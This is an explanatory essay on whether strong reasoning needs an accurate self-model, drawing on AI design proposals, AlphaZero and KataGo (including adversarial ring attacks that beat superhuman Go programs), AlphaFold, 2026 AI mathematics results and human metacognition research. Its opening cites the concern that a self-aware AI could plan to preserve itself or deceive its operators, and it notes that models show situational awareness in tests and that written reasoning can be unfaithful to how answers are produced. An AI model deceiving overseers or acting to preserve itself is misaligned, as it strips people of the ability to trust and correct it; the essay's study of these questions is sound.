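# Whether highly capable reasoning requires an accurate self-model

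## What would it mean for reasoning to require a self-model?

A self-model is any internal state of a system that carries usable information about the system itself. In this broad sense, a student who senses that a proof has gone wrong has a self-model, and so does a laptop that estimates how long its battery will last. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether a system needs a self-model to reason at or above the level of human experts. Some hold that any strong reasoner must keep track of its own thinking, because it has to judge how sure it is, correct its mistakes, decide how much effort to spend and act in a world that contains it. Others hold that a system can solve very hard problems without representing anything about itself.

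The answer matters to AI designers because some of them want a powerful system that does not know what it is. They reason that a system with no representation of itself cannot plan to preserve itself or deceive the people who run it. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an online proposal, describes a question-answering system with no concept of "me" in its world model, the internal model that predicts how the world changes and responds to actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lays out a much larger research plan for the Scientist AI, a machine that would be highly intelligent but have "no built-in situational awareness" and no lasting goals. Situational awareness is a system's information about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is an AI or that somebody is testing it. If capability depends on self-knowledge, these plans fail, because the system will either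 be weak or acquire the self-model its designers tried to keep out.

*The Scientist AI*, an overview from the research organisation LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that a system can understand the world without having preferences about how it turns out. It also accepts that a good estimator must understand the consequences of its own estimates if they influence events. For example, a public forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so an estimator that ignores the effect of its own forecast will get such cases wrong. The proposed remedy is to train the system on hypothetical questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular output, though the overview calls evaluating these hypotheticals accurately an open problem. There is therefore some pressure towards self-knowledge even in a design with no goals, and how much that should worry a designer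 depends on the kind of self-knowledge.

### Three kinds of self-model

Suppose a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements, has one hour to work on a hard conjecture. After forty minutes, most of its promising lines of search have failed, and it lowers its stored confidence score for the current approach from 0.6 to 0.2. This is self-monitoring, in which a signal tracks how a system's own processing is going without representing whose processing it is. The program can switch to another approach when the score falls below some threshold, and it doesn't need to represent itself to do so.

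The prover might also compare its rate of progress with the time left and predict that two lemmas will still be unproved when the hour ends. This is self-prediction, the prediction of one's own later outputs, choices or success. Self-prediction can use a monitoring signal but does not need one, since a record of how long similar theorems took may give just as good a forecast.

Finally, suppose the prover stores facts about computers, including that a certain server will shut down at midnight, and one entry identifies the program running on that server as the prover itself. This entry is a self-concept, a representation of a particular thing in the world as being oneself. It lets the prover infer that the shutdown could interrupt its proof. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that lacks such an entry. The system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and may learn from news stories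 that an AI project is using that machine. It could store everything the press has printed about the project and still never conclude that the project is "me".

Part of this is what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (programs that developers train to predict text), describes it as a loop between the two. The prover's falling confidence is monitoring, and its change of approach is control. Either can be missing. The survey covers one study in which DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, could not detect the length of its own reasoning, and another in which smaller models trained on R1's outputs held a reliable internal estimate of how far through their reasoning they were. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models differ in some fundamental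 way. Perhaps a model can also hold such an estimate without being able to report it.

A system can have a self-concept without having the other two. A chatbot can correctly state that it is a language model and name the company that built it, yet have no signal that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

### Three readings of "require"

On the strictest reading, strong reasoning is impossible without a self-model. In principle, a single system that reasons at the relevant level without one would refute this claim.

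On a more modest reading, a system without a self-model could reach the same answers but would need more computing, more data or more outside help. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) make a case of this sort in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They describe metacognitive AI as AI that can model its own computations and use the model to improve later ones. They expect it to help most where exact analysis fails, either because finding the best response would take infeasible amounts of computing or because the situation lies far outside the system's experience. They also expect appropriate self-models to help a system anticipate its own failures. Yet they concede that much of human metacognition exists to save scarce mental resources, and that a machine with abundant computing may face a different trade-off, although computing costs money for machines too.

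A brute-force system that succeeds without a self-model does not refute the claim that reasoning without one takes more resources. Testing that claim would require comparing systems with and without self-models, given the same resources. The size of the difference also matters, because a designer who wants a system without a self-model might willingly use twice the resources but could not use a thousand times as much.

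Another reading is that reasoning makes no use of the self-model, but the training that produces strong reasoning also produces a self-model, whether or not the system needs it. *The Reasoning Trap*, a position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), argues that rules of inference do not depend on subject matter, so a system that gets better at reasoning about chemistry also gets better at reasoning about itself, provided it already holds some premises about itself. Language models meet this condition because they learn from text that is full of discussion of language models. A prover that has only processed formal mathematics has no such premises, and better inference will not supply them.

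Evidence for this by-product reading is suggestive so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests, but research on what causes it and whether developers can prevent it is still early. Liu and colleagues, however, cite work in which models predicted their own success better than chance, but reasoning models did no better at this than ordinary ones. In another study they cite, which used only digit-manipulation tasks, long chains of reasoning improved performance but made accurate self-assessment harder. Better inference may well contribute to a self-concept, then, without much improving self-monitoring or self-prediction.

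If a self-model is only a by-product of reasoning, it is still a problem for the designers of a self-unaware system, but an easier one. They could in principle remove the self-model, or withhold the premises it is inferred from, without losing capability, which they could not do if reasoning depended on it.

### What counts as accurate

An accurate self-model need not be complete. If a theorem prover represents itself as failing on three in ten theorems of a certain type, and that figure is right, its self-model is accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the prover works. Completeness is a far more demanding standard. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* notes that a system that reasoned about itself perfectly would have to simulate itself, including the simulation, and so on without end. Nobody needs to claim that strong reasoning requires this, since people reason well enough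 without simulating their own brains.

Researchers measure the accuracy of confidence signals in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it marks as 70% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, reports 70% confidence on each, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer could have achieved that by measuring its success rate once and hard-coding the number. Its confidence doesn't discriminate at all, because it doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers.

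The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. You draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system that always reports 70% scores 0.5, because every bet is a tie and ties count as half a win.

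A system can also discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a second system reports 99% confidence in each of its 70 right answers and 95% in each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is about 98% and its success rate is only 70%. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so an engineer with a sample of marked answers can rescale the values to fit the true success rates without losing discrimination. If a system reports the same number every time, rescaling can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

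Real systems fall between these extremes. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, then reports 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.79. A user who discards every answer marked 40% cuts the error rate from 30% to 10% but loses 16 of the 70 right answers.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results for language models and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The exact percentages are specific to the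 simulation, but in general a system can accurately estimate how often it errs and still be poor at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

### The case for necessity and the case against

Four arguments support the view that strong reasoning needs a self-model. The first is that a system that cannot tell its solid answers from its shaky ones has no basis for deciding when to check, look something up or decline to answer. The second is that a system must detect faults in its own work before it can repair them. The third is that no real system has the computing time to think everything through, so it must estimate what further thought would be worth. The fourth is that an agent's own hardware and later choices help determine what happens in the world, so an agent that leaves them out will predict badly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast an agent that is part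 of its world with a video-game player, who stands outside the game and need not think about himself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, stands outside its environment in the same way.

These arguments support different requirements. If the arguments from confidence and error correction succeed, they establish a need for self-monitoring but not for a self-concept, since a theorem prover can abandon a failing approach without representing the server it runs on. The argument from limited time adds a need for at least some short-range self-prediction. Only the argument from being part of the world comes close to establishing a need for a self-concept, and it is strongest for agents that act over long periods and much weaker for a program that proves theorems and stops.

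Those who deny that highly capable reasoning requires an accurate self-model point out that most hard problems are not about the solver. Who is working on the problem does not affect whether a theorem follows from its axioms or which move is best in a chess position. A full description of the problem therefore need not mention the solver, and a system gets better by representing the problem more faithfully and searching more cleverly. Sceptics can grant that confidence signals are useful but treat them as one more quantity in the computation, like the score a prover gives to a promising lemma, or they can leave the checking and the time limits to people or separate software. A probability can also be about the outside world rather than the system that produces it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a predictor that neither acts nor converses. It takes a statement such as "It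 will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that the statement is true, which is 0.05 in the example.

Sceptics can also point to language models. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that models are generally weak to moderate at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and poor at dividing limited effort among several problems. Yet the same kind of system does very well on difficult mathematics. This combination would be hard to explain if strong reasoning required an accurate self-model. Someone who believes it does could answer that poor self-assessment is one of the things still limiting the models. The survey offers some support for this answer. It cites one study in which training a model to verify its own answers improved its reasoning, and another in which overconfidence led models to make poor decisions when they acted as agents.

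## Can a system beat every human at a task without representing itself?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a cleaner test of the sceptics' case than a language model. Nobody can list everything a language model represents, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives the inputs and outputs of AlphaZero's neural network and describes how it searches. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and almost nothing else, and learned by playing against itself. For chess this took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and won 28 and drew the rest. Chess programs had already been stronger than any human for years. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, AlphaZero won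 90 games, drew two and lost eight.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move, as a first guess at how promising the move is. It also returns a value between -1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player about to move. AlphaZero refines these guesses by searching through possible continuations.

The search builds a tree that starts from the current position. In each simulation, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. It runs the network on that position to estimate its value and adds the position to the tree. Then it updates the average value of each move on the path, reversing the sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. In its matches, it had exactly one minute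 per move, so it did not have to manage a clock, and it played the move it had tried most often in the search.

The walk needs a rule for choosing moves. A program that always followed the best average so far might never discover that a neglected move was better, and one that tried all moves equally would spend most of its time on bad ones. AlphaZero uses a compromise inherited from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. At each position it picks the move *a* with the highest score:

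score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for a. N is the number of times the search has chosen any move from this position, n(a) is the number of times it has chosen a, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for high-probability moves that the search has rarely tried.

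Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 choices from this position, so the square root of N is 10.

| Move | Probability P | Tries n | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.30 | 5/71 = 0.070 | 0.370 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | 0.22 | 3/25 = 0.120 | 0.340 |
| C | 0.20 | 6 | 0.10 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.386 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst average, because six tries are not much evidence. If the new position has a value of -0.4 for the player choosing, C's average drops to about 0.03 and its score to about 0.28, and the next simulation goes back to A.

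For Go, the network's input is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the current player's stones in the latest position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's, and one gives the colour of the player to move. The search adds a tree of positions with probabilities, visit counts and average values. None of this describes the program, the machine it runs on or how often its evaluations are wrong.

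The grids for the current player's stones are a poor candidate for even a rudimentary self-concept, because "current player" only means whoever moves next. AlphaZero runs the same network for both sides during its search, and the label switches sides with every move. The visit counts are a better candidate for a self-model, since they record what the search has done so far and the program uses them to decide where to search next. This is a very simple kind of self-monitoring, so AlphaZero has a self-model in the broad sense, and it would play much worse without one.

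### Predicting its own search

AlphaZero's network also learns to predict the results of AlphaZero's own searches, which the network helps guide. After each search in training, the program compares the network's move probabilities with the share of tries that each move received. In the example, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the search had ended there, the shares would have been 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06, and training would have shifted the network's probabilities towards them. Better predictions steer later searches towards better moves, and the results of those searches become new training targets.

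This self-prediction accounts for much of the program's skill. KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains in much the same way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe.

There is some truth in the view that the network is just learning good moves and that its own search happens to be the teacher. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo, the first program in DeepMind's series, started by learning from databases of games. A network trained on other players' moves also produces move probabilities, and those probabilities don't indicate whose moves they predict. Wang and colleagues used this fact to attack KataGo. Their attacking program ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it used KataGo's self-predictions as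 predictions of an opponent.

So AlphaZero depends on self-prediction, and on fairly accurate self-prediction, but has no self-concept.

### Why the player can be left out

The philosopher John Perry explained how something can act successfully without representing itself in *Thought Without Representation* (1986), though he did not have computers in mind. When you reach for a cup of coffee, you need to know where the cup is relative to you, yet you are not in your own field of vision. Perry argues that information about your surroundings can still guide your body correctly because the eyes that take it in and the arm that acts on it belong to the same person.

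Perry's best-known example is Z-land, a small place whose inhabitants never travel and never hear from anyone elsewhere. When they see rain, they say "It's raining" and dress for it. Rain has to fall somewhere, and what they say is true only if it is raining in Z-land. But they don't need a name for Z-land or an idea of it as one place among others, because all the weather they observe and dress for is in Z-land. In Perry's terms, their thoughts "concern" Z-land without being "about" it.

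AlphaZero's values work the same way. A value of 0.3 applies to the player about to move in the current game. The program doesn't need to represent which player or which game that is, because every position it evaluates comes from that game and every move it chooses is played there.

The arrangement stops working when information about other places arrives. If the Z-landers had a radio that reported rain in several towns, they would have to work out which reports applied to them. Similarly, a Go program that could read articles about the weaknesses of various Go programs would need a self-concept to use what it read. The computer in Mexico that reads news about an AI project is in the same situation. AlphaZero doesn't read anything, so it doesn't need a self-concept for this purpose.

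### Confident and losing

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is far beyond human strength.

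Throughout most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo was therefore superhuman at Go but drastically wrong about its chances of winning in this class of positions.

After KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training, the original attack stopped working, but new versions of the attack beat the defended networks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences, including nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. They estimate that KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman.

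| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
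| May 2024, more again | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |

More search helps KataGo but does not fix the problem. KataGo still lost most games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware. This is probably because the search evaluates new positions with the same network, so it repeats the same mistake throughout the tree until the capture is close enough for the search to reach.

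Similar errors occur even when no one is trying to exploit the network. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), another AlphaZero-type network gave White a value of 0.99 in a position from a textbook problem where Black can survive. The solution depends on a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. The study suggests that the network had seen too few examples of this pattern.

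These failures are mistakes about Go, and a network that judged rings correctly would not lose this way, even without any information about itself. In principle, a player could also avoid such losses by registering that it misjudges rings and staying away from them, as players with a known weakness often do. KataGo did neither, and its win estimate did not reflect the danger. I would therefore limit the lesson to ordinary opponents, against whom KataGo's lack of information about its weakness makes almost no difference. Against someone who looks for the weakness, it can lose nearly every game. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, so strictly speaking KataGo does not beat every human.

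The problem was still open in 2026. KataGo's developers released new networks based on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that they give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. There seems to be no published test of the ring attack against them. The new design alone is not much reassurance, because Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a related design, and ring attacks beat it too.

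In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), describes a quiet deciding game in which Shin avoided fights and secured territory, with no sign of a ring attack. It also gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of that game, and cites a Korean newspaper as saying that KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had the same head start. Both claims can be true only if the 99% is not a forecast for a human playing KataGo. The figure presumably came from a Go program, and such programs learn their estimates from games against themselves. It would then be the chance of winning from that position if both players were equally strong. Such an estimate can be excellent for choosing moves and still be far off as a forecast of the program's own results.

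### A case outside games

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows the same separation between ability and self-representation in a scientific task. It predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, which no human can do by inspection. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as making very complex statistical associations that researchers cannot spell out but that seem to work.

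AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 that predicts how accurately the system has placed it. Its developers trained the system to predict this score by comparing its predicted structures with known ones. Biologists rely on this self-model to decide which parts of a structure to trust, but AlphaFold does not need it to compute the structure. Without the score, AlphaFold would produce the same coordinates but would not indicate which ones were doubtful.

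Mathematics is a stronger test of reasoning than Go or protein folding, which arguably don't require reasoning in the full sense because a narrow system can succeed at them by getting very good at one kind of pattern.

### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for mathematics. The company later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of further results on long-standing open problems.

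A larger result followed in October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that, roughly, waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other central problems in analysis. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key step was a newly constructed partial differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

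An AI system's proof about waves doesn't show that the system did some of the hardest reasoning there is without a self-model. The proof doesn't refer to whoever found it, but the system that found it can still have a self-model. A general language model has at least a thin self-concept, since its training text discusses language models, and it may have much more. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem also knows her own name, so her success doesn't show whether somebody without a name could have proved it.

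AlphaZero can serve as a counterexample because we can check that it has no self-concept. We can't check this for the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Much the same is true of the model that wrote the local smoothing proof. OpenAI has said less about that model, but it was very probably a language model too, because it wrote its proof in ordinary language as well as in Lean.

The results don't support the other side either, since a model can carry information about itself without using it. Reading the model's written reasoning would not settle whether it does. A model may write that it is unsure of a step and go back to check it, which looks like self-monitoring, but researchers have found that such text can have little to do with how a model gets its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little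 effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model performed no worse on a formal task. The newest models may differ, but outsiders cannot easily check. For the unit-distance proof, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning rather than the original.

The length of the proofs is a better argument for self-monitoring. A long proof fails if a single essential step is wrong, so a model that produces a correct one without outside help has probably caught some of its own errors along the way. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated to Quanta Magazine that the model did not use Lean for the unit-distance proof. This suggests self-monitoring, but how strongly depends on how many attempts failed. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems,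 and outside mathematicians then checked it. If a model produces many proofs and people keep the good ones, the model doesn't have to tell good proofs from bad ones, though this doesn't settle whether outside checking can replace self-monitoring altogether.

The most informative experiment would be to train a prover only on formal mathematics, with no text about computers or AI, and give it as much compute as a general model. Such a prover would probably still have scores that track its search, as AlphaZero does, but no self-concept. If it proved theorems as hard as local smoothing, that would refute the claim that mathematics requires a self-concept. If it fell far short, the result would be harder to interpret, because the prover would also lack the ordinary mathematics that a general model learns from text.

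## Are people who perform well also good judges of their own performance?

Everyone has a self-concept, so people can't serve as a counterexample in the way AlphaZero does. But people differ in how well they judge their own performance, and brain damage can impair that judgement without impairing the performance. If strong performance required accurate self-judgement, the best performers should also be among the best judges of themselves.

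### Scoring the judgement separately from the task

In a typical experiment, participants answer two questions on every trial. The first is about the world, such as whether a faint pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. The second is how confident they are that their first answer was right.

Psychologists often score the first answer with a measure called d′ (d-prime). The idea is that each pattern gives the viewer a noisy impression, which a number can represent. Over many trials, the impressions from left patterns and from right patterns form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If the viewer is only guessing, the curves coincide and d′ is 0. Researchers calculate it from the answers:

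d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of left patterns that the viewer calls "left", and F is the share of right patterns that the viewer wrongly calls "left". The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −1, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

The second answer gets a score in the same units, called meta-d′, which Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, credits to Maniscalco and Lau (2012). Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with ideal self-judgement would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

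Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 84 right, with a d′ of 2. Both say they are sure of 52 answers. Ann is sure of 50 of her right answers and only 2 of her 16 wrong ones, which is what ideal self-judgement would give, so her meta-d′ is also about 2. Ben is sure of 47 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and his meta-d′ is about 1. If each could look up every answer they were unsure of, Ann would still have two mistakes and Ben five.

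The ratio meta-d′/d′, which researchers call metacognitive efficiency, is about 1 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Researchers need this ratio because skill at the task raises scores on simpler measures. *How to measure metacognition* explains that people separate their right answers from their wrong ones more easily when they are good at the task, so a skilled person can have a higher AUROC than a novice without being any better at self-judgement. The ratio can exceed 1. According to *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, this may happen when people answer under time pressure, perhaps because they notice a mistake just after making it.

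### When brain damage impairs only the judgement

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, used this ratio to compare seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead), eleven with damage to the temporal lobe (at the side of the brain), and nineteen healthy people. All the patients had undergone surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier.

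In the perception task, participants saw two circles filled with dots for 0.7 seconds and said which held more. The program made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each mistake, which kept everyone at a similar success rate. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for up to a minute and a half, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied. Participants did 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer.

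| | Anterior prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: right answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Dots: meta-d′/d′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: meta-d′/d′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage did as well as everyone else at judging the dots and were about as confident overall, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which of their answers were right. They had no such trouble with words, so they had not lost self-judgement in general.

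The study had only seven patients, and their damage extended into neighbouring areas. Judging one's own perception may also be harder than judging one's own memory, in which case damage to a single system could produce both results. The researchers think this is less likely because the two tasks made similar demands. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that efficiency was correlated across five of six pairs of tasks, so the ability is probably not wholly separate for each kind of task.

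A more important limit on what the experiment shows about what reasoning requires is that participants had no use for their confidence. They received no feedback and could not go back to an answer, so poor self-judgement could not lower their scores. It does cause problems outside the laboratory. Fleming and colleagues note that patients with brain injuries, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions who are less aware of their deficits also engage less with treatment and take their medication less reliably. The lesion result shows that a person with poor self-monitoring can still make quick single judgements normally. Poor self-monitoring might do more harm in a fifty-step problem, where somebody has to decide which step to recheck.

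Surgeons have also produced a failure of awareness directly. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients awake during brain surgery moved a hand and reported how the movement was going. Stimulating either of two brain areas stopped the hand, but patients failed to notice only when the area was the premotor cortex.

### Performing without knowing it

Blindsight is a more dramatic example of people performing well without knowing it. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people convinced that they see nothing in part of their visual field. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied one such patient, known as D.B. When they pressed him to guess, he pointed fairly accurately at spots of light in the blind area and told horizontal lines from vertical ones far better than chance. He believed he was only guessing, and his results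 surprised him. Healthy people can show a milder effect. *Knowing that you know that you know?* notes that if an image is ambiguous enough, people can answer better than chance while having no confidence in their answers.

Blindsight falls far short of expert performance, though. D.B. could detect much less in his blind area than a person with normal sight would, and patients like him seldom use visual information from that area until someone asks them to guess. Someone who believes that self-monitoring is necessary could take this as support, since a person who doesn't register having information has little reason to act on it. Researchers also disagree about whether these patients have no visual experience or a faint one that they hesitate to call seeing.

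Goldberg, Harel and Malach (2006), in *When the Brain Loses Its Self*, scanned healthy volunteers who were rapidly sorting pictures and sounds, for example by whether a picture showed an animal. The volunteers also considered how similar material made them feel. This introspection raised activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, and the fast sorting suppressed activity in the same regions. The researchers concluded that perception does not need self-related processing and can occur while that processing is suppressed, which fits the common experience of losing oneself in a task.

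The result applies to little more than the thought "how do I feel about this?". A person can stop asking that question and still keep track of their errors, and the brain regions that respond to introspection may not be the ones that track errors. In their review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) link judgements of past performance to the lateral prefrontal cortex and suggest that predictions of future performance may depend on the medial part. If they are right, self-monitoring and self-prediction are partly separate in the brain as well as in theory. People also sort pictures almost automatically, so the same suppression may not occur when a mathematician checks a proof.

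### Intelligence, learning and self-judgement

Most people have some idea of how intelligent they are, though not a very good one. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis of 115 samples totaling 36,833 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and measured intelligence. This means that measured intelligence accounts for about 9% of the variation in self-assessments.

Studies of metacognitive efficiency suggest that more intelligent people are mostly no better at judging their own performance. In the lesion study, people with higher IQs remembered more words, but IQ had no detectable relationship with efficiency. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* found that more than 99% of the variation in efficiency was unrelated to scores on a test of abstract reasoning, a test of memory for digits and a planning puzzle.

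Other measures of self-judgement give more mixed results. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of recent research, reports that many studies find an imperfect link between intelligence and metacognition. One reason is that people cannot inspect their memories directly, so they rely on cues such as how familiar a subject feels. In one study it covers, people remembered facts best in the subjects they knew most about, but were also most overconfident in those subjects.

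The best evidence on learning suggests that people who remember more are slightly worse at predicting which items they will remember. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied material, predicted item by item what they would remember, and then took a recall test. The correlation between how much people remembered and how accurately they predicted it was −0.10. In a new experiment with 481 adults learning Swahili words, the correlation was −0.27.

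Hu and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence. Strong learners remember many of the items they expected to forget, which lowers the accuracy of their predictions. The main measure in these studies is a rank correlation known as gamma, and *How to measure metacognition* warns that such measures can mix up self-judgement with skill and bias. Hu and colleagues found no spurious relationship when they tested for this with simulated learners. They also found the same pattern when they used AUROC, and when they measured learning and self-judgement in separate tasks. A correlation of −0.10 is too small to support a strong claim that good learners are bad judges of themselves, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that they learn well because they judge themselves well.

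### Experts with a scoreboard

Tournament chess players, unlike most laboratory subjects, get years of feedback through a public rating that goes up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 players from 22 countries with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

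On average, players put their true strength 89 points above their rating. Under the standard formula, a player with an 89-point advantage would score about 62 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. Ratings lag behind when players improve, so some of these players may have been right. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

An error of 89 points is modest on a scale where well over 1,000 points separate a beginner from the world champion. Most of these players could beat nearly anyone who doesn't play in tournaments, and they knew roughly how strong they were. But they still overestimated their strength after two decades of correction.

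The top-rated players were well calibrated, and the lowest-rated overestimated themselves most. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) had found something similar when they asked chess and poker players to predict their tournament results. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that those players expected to do better than they did, and that weaker players' predictions were further off. Psychologists have been arguing about this pattern since 1999, so it doesn't settle whether self-knowledge comes with skill.

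### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In a study published in 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them how well they had done. The bottom quarter scored at around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a bad answer as to give a good one, so poor performers don't know how poor they are.

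Critics say that the same graph would appear even if weak and strong performers had equal insight into their own ability. If everyone in a class guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 47.5 points, and the top quarter, at about 87.5, would underestimate themselves by 27.5. The weakest students would look deluded and the strongest modest, although nobody in the class knew anything about their own ability. Real guesses carry some information, but when they track ability imperfectly, people at the extremes tend to guess too close to the middle. This is regression to the mean, and a general tendency to rate oneself above average makes the errors larger at the bottom than at the top.

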